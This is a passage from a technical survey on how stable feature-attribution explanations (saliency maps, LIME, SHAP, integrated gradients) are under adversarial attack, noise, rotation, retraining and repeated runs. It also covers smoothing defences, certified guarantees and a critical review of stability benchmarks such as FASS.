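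Explanations that point to training examples were fragile too. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of a larger network, Inception v3, to tell roses from sunflowers using 1,000 pictures. They then altered 200 test images with a single-step attack designed to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. With ε = 8, only 2 of the 5 most influential images stayed in the top 5 on average, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network became more confident that it was a sunflower. Random noise had much less effect, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the influences before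 and after.

### Steering an explanation to a chosen picture, 2019

Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h(x′) is its explanation, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping the predicted class. The weight γ sets the balance between them.

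The target was usually the explanation of another, randomly chosen photograph, so a picture of a dog could get the heatmap of a cat. In one demonstration it was a line of text saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods, using VGG-16:

- the plain gradient
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
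- guided backpropagation
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer
- pattern attribution, a variant of the gradient that uses patterns learned from data

For every method, the new maps closely resembled their targets. The predicted class never changed, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by about one thousandth. The attack gave comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

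These are all fairly small convolutional networks, but other models have the same problem. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks the explanations of ResNet-18 and of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack changed the transformer's predictions less than ResNet's but changed its explanations more.

### The worst case and the typical case

A successful attack proves that the explanation for that input can't be guaranteed stable under perturbations of that size, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of stability, because a better search might succeed. Attack experiments also don't measure how often an explanation would change if nobody were trying to change it.

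Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAFARI*, measured the worst case and the frequency separately. To find the worst case, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 1,000 perturbations and repeatedly combines and alters the most successful ones. It needs only the model's predictions and the explanations, so it also works on LIME and SHAP. They compared it with random sampling, giving each method 500,000 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input was 315 with the genetic algorithm and 40 with random sampling. Random sampling alone would have made the explanations look several times more stable than they were, and the genetic algorithm can also miss the true worst case.

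Huang and colleagues estimated how often a random perturbation changes the map but leaves the prediction correct. They count a map as changed if its Pearson correlation with the original, which compares scores rather than ranks, falls below 0.4. Such changes can be too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Their method, subset simulation, keeps the tenth of the samples whose maps changed most, generates new samples whose maps changed at least as much, and repeats. If five rounds each keep a tenth, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. One estimate on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, took 35,000 samples, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 10¹⁵.

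The results for normally trained networks, averaged over 100 images, were:

| Dataset | Lowest correlation the search found | Probability that random noise changes the map |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | about 1 in 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | about 1 in 120 million |
| CelebA | 0.08 | about 1 in 2.4 billion |

On every dataset, the new map in the worst case has almost nothing in common with the old one, but on two of them a random perturbation would almost never produce such a map. These probabilities come from averaged logarithms, so they describe a typical image, and some images could be far less stable. In another experiment, with ten CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of average gives a probability of about 45%.

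These tiny probabilities can be consistent with the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that random noise replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels, because a map can lose most of its top pixels and still correlate well with the original, especially if its overall shape survives. Ghorbani and colleagues also used larger images and moved every pixel by the full ε, while Huang and colleagues drew perturbations of all sizes up to a limit. Neither kind of noise is much like the changes introduced by a new camera or a different scanner, so the probabilities don't directly apply to everyday use.

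Huang and colleagues also searched for perturbations that change the predicted class but not the map. With the best ones, the new map had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 with the original, so a familiar-looking heatmap does not guarantee that the prediction is still right.

### Smoothing the explanation or retraining the model

The simplest defence is to smooth the explanation without changing the model. SmoothGrad does this by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image. Dombrowski and colleagues used their curvature bound to propose β-smoothing, which computes the explanation with a small-β softplus in place of relu. For a one-layer network, they prove that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a nearly normal noise distribution. In deeper networks, the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

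β-smoothing and SmoothGrad both largely restored the original explanation of a manipulated image. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could, and found them substantially harder to manipulate but not immune. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as the plain gradient, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Neither method guarantees that a particular map will resist manipulation, and a smoothed map may be less faithful to the original network.

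Another defence is to change the training. The extra work falls mostly on the developer, since explaining an image afterwards takes no longer than before. The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) found almost no benefit on MNIST. Under attack, the overlap in the top quarter of the pixels was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. Huang and colleagues called the same kind of training "surprisingly effective", although it lowered accuracy. It raised the worst-case correlation from 0.06 to 0.21 on MNIST, from 0.02 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.55 on CelebA.

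The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the attacks and similarity measures were different, and a correlation of 0.21 still counts as a changed map by Huang and colleagues' threshold. Only the CelebA result passes that threshold. Levine and colleagues got better results by training directly against attacks on the explanation, with an overlap above 80%, but this method came with no guarantee.

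Huang and colleagues also tried penalising a large Hessian during training. On MNIST this raised the worst-case correlation only to 0.17, but it reduced the probability of a changed map from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1.7 billion. This defence is therefore much more useful against accidental noise than against an attacker.

Networks that resist attacks on their predictions also tend to have better-looking saliency maps, which makes it easy to overrate them. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) trained networks with different degrees of resistance and measured how closely each gradient map aligned with its input image. More resistant networks had better-aligned maps, though the effect levelled off on MNIST. However, this alignment does not measure whether a map stays stable when the input changes slightly.

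### Certified guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change an explanation by more than a stated amount. Levine and colleagues gave the first certificate for top-k overlap. They add noise to many copies of an image and compute a gradient map for each. In each map, they set a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's final score p is the fraction of copies in which it gets a 1.

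Averaging over noise limits how fast p can change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has length ρ (the square root of the sum of its squared values), a score of p can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that ρ is half of σ. A pixel with a score of 0.90 can then fall to 0.78 at most, and by the same reasoning a pixel with 0.40 can rise to 0.60 at most. The first will still rank above the second, whatever the attacker does. Counting such pairs gives a minimum for the top-k overlap.

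The main drawback is the number of noisy copies required. With the usual 50 copies of an ImageNet photograph, the scores are so uncertain that the order of two pixels can be certified only if their scores differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead, so each explanation required 8,192 gradient computations.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any attribution method. They label every pixel as inside or outside the top K% and repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image. The method certifies a pixel if a statistical test shows that it would get the same label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and otherwise abstains. When the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.15, the certificate covers every perturbation of length up to σΦ⁻¹(0.75),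 or 0.10.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models, one of them a vision transformer. For maps computed at the input pixels, most gradient-based methods had almost no pixels certified, including integrated gradients, which Ghorbani and colleagues had found hardest to attack. LRP did much better, and RISE, which averages the model's outputs over randomly masked images, did best. RISE needs 6,000 masked images for a single map, so 100 noisy copies take 600,000 runs of the model. Because of the computation required, they limited the whole evaluation to 100 images. A high rate of certified pixels isn't enough to make a map useful. When they computed the plain gradient at the last layer of the convolutional networks, many pixels were certified because the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern every time.

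The certified perturbations are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph changes each by 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. Moving every value by 8 levels, as in the 2017 experiments, gives a perturbation of length about 12, more than a hundred times the certified size. The certificate applies only to the voted map, not the original. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, which attackers can do to make its explanations misleading.

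*Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed attribution maps before and after an attack. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives limits on how much explanations from methods that remove features, such as SHAP and LIME, can change when the input or the model changes slightly.

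*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in a different sense. An explanation is stable if the model, shown only the highlighted features, keeps its prediction when a few more are revealed. In the paper's example, a vision transformer recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest, but revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

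To rule this out, they average the model's predictions over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can then change a class probability by at most λ. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction stays the same for up to (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ) added features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = ¼, the limit is 1.4, so the guarantee covers one extra patch. A smaller λ would extend the guarantee to more patches, but each copy would keep less of the image and the model would make more mistakes. The guarantee also holds only for the averaged model.

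Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the averaging by estimating how often the prediction stays the same instead of testing whether it always does. They repeatedly add up to r random features to the highlighted ones and run the original model. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, whatever the size of the model or the input. This takes far less computation than the pixel certificates, but even at a rate of 99%, an attacker could still find one of the 1% of additions that change the prediction.

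Certification is much less developed for explanations than for predictions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) calls the tools for predictions mature and writes that certification for explanations "barely exists". *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends stability guarantees to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model.

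## Stability measured under noise, rotation and compression

For most people who use explanations, images change because of sensor noise, a tilted camera or a compressed file, not because of an attacker. Researchers have several scores for how much an explanation changes when the input does, and each has weaknesses that affect what its results mean.

### The stability scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate in 2018. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the estimate is

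L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. In the max example, the ratio for the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) is 100 with the plain gradient and 0.5 after softplus smoothing with β = 1.

Near a kink the ratio has no upper limit, so the estimate depends on how close to the kink the search gets. The estimate also depends on the units of the attributions, so multiplying every attribution by ten makes it ten times larger, although the heatmap looks the same. Comparing methods whose scores have different scales is therefore risky. In the investor example, the first investment's score is 1.05 with the gradient and 105,000 with gradient times input.

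Max-sensitivity leaves out the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENS(x) = max over x′ within r of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

With a radius just large enough to include both inputs in the max example, max-sensitivity is 1.41 for the plain gradient and 0.007 after smoothing. The score is finite if the attributions are bounded, which makes it easier to estimate than the Lipschitz ratio. Programs usually draw random inputs within the radius and keep the largest change. Huang and colleagues showed that this can miss the worst case by a wide margin. The user also has to choose the radius r, and the score still depends on the units.

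An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect zero on both scores. Yeh and colleagues warn that lowering an explanation's sensitivity might push it towards this "vacuous constant explanation". However, according to Sarpong and Commey, the same work proves that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, leaves it at least as good at predicting changes in the model's output.

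*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) introduced three relative scores, which also take the model's behaviour into account. Relative input stability compares percentage changes:

RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

The divisions inside the bars are feature by feature, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Relative output stability instead divides by the change in the model's raw class scores, and relative representation stability divides by the relative change in one of its hidden layers. A large change in the explanation therefore raises these two scores less if the model processes two similar inputs very differently.

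Percentage changes avoid the problem of units, but they are undefined at zero and can become very large near it. In the max example, the plain gradient for x₂ is 0 at the first input, so its percentage change is undefined. After smoothing, relative input stability is about 1. But the output is the same at both inputs, so relative output stability would divide by zero, and software has to replace the zero with a small constant. The score is 14 with a constant of 0.001 and 141 with a constant of 0.0001. The score therefore depends on the choice of constant whenever the explanation changes but the output doesn't.

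These scores are still in use. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a variant of integrated gradients and reports max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability on six network architectures. For every score and architecture, the middle half of the new method's results doesn't overlap with that of any competing method, so the improvement is larger than the usual variation between images. However, an explanation that is the same for every input would score even better on all three.

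### The first comparisons, 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used their estimate in one of the first systematic comparisons of explanation methods. They tested LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. To find the worst nearby input, they used Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. They made 200 attempts per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

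The models explained on standard tabular datasets were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Only LIME and SHAP were tested on these, since the gradient-based methods need access to the inside of a neural network. Two almost identical entries in a dataset of Boston house prices got considerably different explanations. The columns of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, hold categories, so tiny changes to them make little sense. Instead, about 600 real test cases were compared with one another to find close pairs with different explanations.

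Small changes to 100 handwritten digits significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods. LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient-based methods. LIME did worst on the digits, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed to its use of a few large superpixels. They also added random noise to a digit, without searching for a change that would disrupt the explanation. The predicted probability barely changed, but the maps from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. The search took too long to repeat often on full-size photographs, so they ran it on only a few, including the bull mastiff.

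The smaller number of attempts probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are, since a shorter search finds fewer bad cases. But LIME samples at random, so its explanations differ somewhat even for identical inputs. Dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs produces a large ratio, so some of LIME's poor result may come from the random sampling rather than the change in the input.

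Stability also depends on the model being explained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but that both gave quite different explanations for some neighbouring points when the model was a small neural network.

### A benchmark with realistic changes, 2026

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS) of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaces the search with five fixed changes to each image:

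- a rotation by 15 degrees, as from a handheld camera
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels, as from an imprecise crop
- 50% more brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, where pixel values run from 0 to 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40, which is fairly strong

The tests used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. The models were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The explanation methods were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME.

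FASS compares two explanations only if the predicted class is the same before and after the change. An attribution explains the score of one class, so if a rotation changes the prediction from "cat" to "fox", the second heatmap explains a different class and should look different. Without this filter, a model whose predictions often change would make every explanation method look unstable. Earlier work, including the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, used the same condition, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out that common software toolkits don't enforce it.

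A pair passes the filter even if the model's confidence in the class drops from 95% to 40%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting that drop as a possible extension. The filter also removes the images that a change affects most, so the scores for each model and each kind of change come from a different, relatively easy set of images.

These are the average results on ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation as printed | Top-100 Jaccard overlap | Average of the three |
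|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The printed rank correlations are probably already rescaled. By the paper's definition, the average uses the rescaled value (ρ + 1)/2, and the last column is exactly the average of the three printed numbers. If so, the actual rank correlations are about 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for LIME. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well even though its maps shift, but a rank correlation of 0.16 would mean that it preserves very little of the ranking.

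The Jaccard values correspond to roughly 48 shared features out of 100 for Grad-CAM, 11 for integrated gradients and 13 for LIME. The LIME number doesn't mean much, because the program cuts each image into about 100 superpixels and gives every colour value in a superpixel the same score. A typical superpixel has about 500 pixels, or 1,500 colour values, so which values make the top 100 depends on how the software breaks ties.

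### Problems with the retention rates

The retention rate is the share of pairs that pass the filter. The paper gives a rate of 63.3% for ImageNet and describes it as an average over all models and changes. That can't be right, because the highest rates it reports for any model and dataset are 94.4% for noise, 88.1% for rotation, 11.7% for JPEG compression, 9.0% for brightness and 0.6% for the shift, which average only 41%.

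The 63.3% figure can be traced to the supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. On ImageNet, an average of 55% of predictions stay the same after rotation and 71% after adding noise, and 63.3% is the mean of these two rates. Fewer than 0.1% stay the same under each of the other three changes, so the average over all five is about 25%. The paper makes a similar error in its overall rate for rotation, where the reported 30.9% matches the supplement only if ImageNet counts as zero, and the correct average is 49%.

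With 40,000 ImageNet photographs, a rate below 0.1% leaves fewer than 40 pairs per model. The ImageNet results for shifts, brightness and compression are therefore based on very little data. The paper states that every combination of conditions has at least 553 pairs, which is impossible at these rates.

Such low rates are suspicious. An error in the evaluation code seems a more likely cause than the one Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest, which is that the black strip left by the shift confuses the models. Rotation leaves black corners, yet more than half of the predictions stay the same. It is also hard to see why ordinary JPEG compression would change nearly every prediction when strong noise changes fewer than a third.

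The other two datasets have a different problem, because nobody trained the models for them. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes and received tiny pictures enlarged to seven times their width. For COCO, a new output layer with 80 classes replaced the old one, apparently without training. The class scores therefore mean little, but Grad-CAM still averaged 0.671 on COCO, so an explanation can be fairly stable even when the score it explains is nearly meaningless.

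The most useful results are therefore those for noise and rotation on ImageNet. Averaged over the four networks, the combined scores in the supplement are:

| Method | Noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Under noise, the methods rank in the same order on all four networks, so this ranking is the benchmark's most solid result. The exact values are less reliable, since Grad-CAM's average on ImageNet over all five changes is 0.81 in the supplement but 0.72 in the paper.

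Grad-CAM's lead also comes partly from its low resolution. On the convolutional networks, its map has only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so small local changes mostly average out. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM scores only slightly higher than integrated gradients under noise (0.82 against 0.77).

### Should a heatmap stay in place or move with the object?

When a photograph of a dog is rotated by 15 degrees, a heatmap that correctly follows the dog rotates too. The FASS paper describes comparing the heatmaps from before and after position by position, so a correct heatmap would be scored as unstable. Gajjar's project page for the benchmark, *FASS.app*, lists a step called "Align perturbed and original", but neither the paper nor its supplement describes such a step.

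If the maps were not aligned, the misalignment hurt detailed maps more than coarse ones. This rotation moves a point 60 pixels from the centre by about 16 pixels, which is half a Grad-CAM cell but enough to completely misalign a map with a separate score for every pixel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claim that tests with noise alone overestimate stability depends on the rotation results, so it is also uncertain.

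Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define the two possible standards. Suppose that g is a change such as a shift, and that the model's output is the same for x and for the changed input gx. An explanation is invariant if φ(gx) = φ(x), meaning that it stays exactly the same. It is equivariant if φ(gx) = gφ(x), meaning that it undergoes the same change as the input. They measure both with a similarity s, averaged over all the changes in question:

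invariance = average over g of s(φ(gx), φ(x))

equivariance = average over g of s(φ(gx), gφ(x))

For attributions, s is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if no pixel has a nonzero score in both. For example, a model might detect a bright pixel anywhere in a strip of four. If the second pixel is bright, a correct attribution is (0, 1, 0, 0). After the strip is shifted by one pixel, it is (0, 0, 1, 0). The invariance is 0 because the two attributions don't overlap, and the equivariance is 1 because the attribution moved with the bright pixel.

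A saliency map should be equivariant, meaning that rotating the image should rotate the map in the same way. Explanations that don't refer to positions, such as a list of the most influential training images, should be invariant, so rotation should leave them unchanged.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for an invariant model, many gradient-based and perturbation-based methods are equivariant if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged and only rearranges the input values. A plain black image satisfies the first condition, but a randomly drawn baseline usually doesn't. A 90-degree rotation of a square image satisfies the second, but a 15-degree rotation doesn't because it blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners.

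The experiments used models that are invariant by design, so any loss of equivariance had to come from the explanation method. One model classified small pictures of clothing, which were shifted so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. It gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the map from GradientSHAP, which uses random baselines, clearly changed.

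The results were worse for ordinary networks, which are at best nearly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on randomly shifted copies of its training data. Its predictions hardly changed under shifts, but its attributions lost much of their equivariance. They also followed the training of a network with a built-in tendency to ignore rotations and reflections. Its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout, but the equivariance of its gradient broke down. Aligned maps would therefore probably still show some real instability under rotation, but the FASS scores can't separate it from the movement of the object.

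### Choosing which inputs count as similar

Every stability score assumes that the two inputs being compared are similar enough that they should have similar explanations. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's output should help determine whether two inputs are similar enough. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still looked much like the original.

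They count two inputs as similar if they are close together and the model's raw score for the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their robustness score is the average distance between the explanations of such inputs. To produce the inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate generator for each original image, using about 1,500 copies of it. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

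Kiourti and colleagues then trained a good and a bad model on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Their score ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both models. An older score, which compares an image with nearby training images of the same predicted class, ranked the methods differently for the two models, placing integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 model but fourth for the bad one.

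They take the constant order as evidence that their score measures the explanation method rather than the model. But the score uses the plain distance between attributions, so a method that produces small values could rank well on any model. Their requirement for similar outputs is also loose, because they deliberately chose a large δ (5 in their examples). If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the raw score can lower a probability from 99% to 40%. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by their score, but it came last on a faithfulness test.

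Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, create similar inputs that stay close to real data. This matters most for tables, where adding noise to each value independently can produce implausible combinations. They group the records into small clusters and mix each case slightly with the central record of a nearby cluster. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and wants a $10,000 loan, and the central record has an income of $60,000 and a loan of $20,000. Mixing in 5% of the central record gives $41,000 and $10,500, so income and loan size rise together, as they tend to in the data.

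The researchers make at least 100 variations of each case, keep those with the same predicted class and average the rank correlations between the explanations. They adjust the strength of the changes so that about 95% of the variations keep the predicted class. The explanations combine the rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP. With a threshold of 0.80 for the average correlation, 62.8% of the cases in the home-equity credit dataset HELOC had robust explanations and 28.0% did not. The remaining 9.2% passed the threshold but lay among cases that tended to fail it.

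To test whether the score is meaningful, Vascotto and colleagues trained three different networks on each dataset. They expected the networks to disagree more often on cases with non-robust explanations. On HELOC, the networks disagreed on 44% of these cases and 18% of the cases with robust explanations. The pattern was much weaker on several other datasets. On a mushroom dataset, all three networks were always right, yet nearly 99% of the explanations failed the robustness threshold.

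The data-based variations weren't always better than random noise. On Adult, a census dataset, the robustness scores separated agreement from disagreement better with random noise, with an area under the curve of 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the data-based variations. Guessing would give 0.5.

### A combined reliability index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes an index that puts several kinds of stability on one scale:

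ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. Separate versions of the stability score cover noise, duplicated features, retraining, shifts in the data and the passage of time. A score of 1 means the explanation never changes.

The index also depends on the units of the scores. In the loan example with five scores, where the rank correlation fell to 0, the distance between the two explanations is 0.47 and the index is 0.68. Dividing all the scores by 100 raises the index to 0.995, although the applicant still gets two new main reasons. This may partly explain why integrated gradients reaches 0.992 under noise on CIFAR-10 but looks much less stable in other studies.

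A constant explanation scores a perfect 1 on the index, as the paper acknowledges. In one of its tests, the features chosen by a constant explanation had no predictive value. Those chosen by gradient times input accounted for 87% of the variation in the target, but that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time. The paper therefore recommends using the index together with a measure of usefulness.

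The published comparison of methods is also hard to rely on. It lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, but drift is an average distance and can't be negative. MCIR, the best method in the table, has zero drift everywhere, but this follows from how its values are constructed and wasn't measured.

### Synonyms in text

Studies of text change words, because noise can't be added to a sentence the way it can to an image. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, three language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym from a dictionary database, and explained the predictions with SHAP.

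Sakib and colleagues measure stability as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of reviews with the same label. Replacing words in the reviews lowered this score by 10% to 14% for BERT and by 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. On one test set, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095. They describe DistilBERT's explanations as more robust to the new wording, but its score, already close to zero, fell by 13% to 15%.

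The score compares the explanations of different reviews, not the explanations of the same review before and after rewording. Two negative reviews can use entirely different words, so low similarity between their explanations is normal and doesn't indicate instability. The drop shows that explanations became less alike across reviews, but not how much any one review's explanation changed. Measuring that would require matching each word with its synonym and comparing the two words' scores.

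## Repeated runs, retrained models and competing methods

An explanation can also change when the input stays the same. LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP depend on random numbers, so a second run on the same model and input can return a different explanation. Retraining the model or switching to another explanation method can also change the explanation. Those changes are harder to interpret, because the new explanation may be just as correct as the old one.

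### The same model, explained twice

Suppose that, with unlimited samples, LIME would give income a weight of 0.10 and loan size a weight of 0.08. A real run uses a limited number, so each weight has a random error, say with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two weights has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03, or 0.042, about twice the true difference of 0.02. Loan size therefore ranks above income in about 32% of runs, and two people who each run LIME once would disagree about the order 43% of the time. With sixteen times as many samples, the standard deviations fall to a quarter, and the order reverses in about 3% of runs.

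*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) measured this kind of variation on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The researchers trained a random forest to classify cases as benign or malignant, then ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 samples per run. Each run listed five features, but only three appeared consistently. In a comparison of 20 runs, LIME always chose the same top two features, but their order varied. Pairs of runs agreed on the top feature 61% of the time, which corresponds to 15 runs ranking one feature first and 5 ranking the other first.

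The variation was much larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours. LIME treats these as 600 separate features. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between runs for 50 test cases on each task, along with the results of S-LIME, the more stable version that Zhou and colleagues propose:

| Top features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
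|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

An overlap of 0.34 means that two runs on the same patient typically share only two or three of their top five features.

S-LIME adds samples until the choice of features is unlikely to change. The version of LIME it builds on selects features one at a time. At each step, S-LIME checks whether the gap between the two leading candidates is large enough to survive a second run. If it isn't, S-LIME starts again with a larger number of samples:

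n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here n is the current number of samples. Z_p is the gap divided by its typical change between runs, and Z_α is the value Z_p has to reach, 1.645 for a 5% risk of reversal. In the income example, the gap is 0.02 and typically changes by 0.06 between runs, so Z_p is 0.33 and S-LIME would need about 24 times as many samples.

This requires more computation, because each sample requires a run of the model. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 samples for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. They need a limit because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally, so the final order of those features is still arbitrary.

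Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, remove LIME's randomness altogether. DLIME divides the training records into clusters, finds the cluster that contains the nearest neighbour of the case being explained, and fits the linear model to the records in that cluster. Its explanations were identical over ten runs. LIME's explanations had an average Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) between runs of 9% to 58%, depending on the dataset and model, though each figure comes from a single test case.

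DLIME's perfect score was inevitable because it makes no random choices. Fixing LIME's random seed would have the same effect without making the explanation any more accurate. DLIME also has much less data to work with. LIME used 5,000 samples per explanation, while one of the medical datasets had only 80 usable records, 64 of them used for training. DLIME formed only two clusters in every dataset, so the larger one held at least half of the records, too many to be a close neighbourhood of one patient.

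In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose running LIME several times, without changing the method, and computing two scores from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index is based on how often the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's weight overlap between runs. They tested the indices on a credit model trained with loan records from Italian financial institutions. With ten runs per explanation, the indices distinguished a stable configuration of LIME from an unstable one and took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

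But neither index measures how features are ranked. In the income example, both features could appear in every run, and each feature's confidence intervals would overlap in more than 99% of pairs of runs. Both indices would then be close to 100 even though the features swap places in a third of the runs. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent across runs and still approximate the model poorly.

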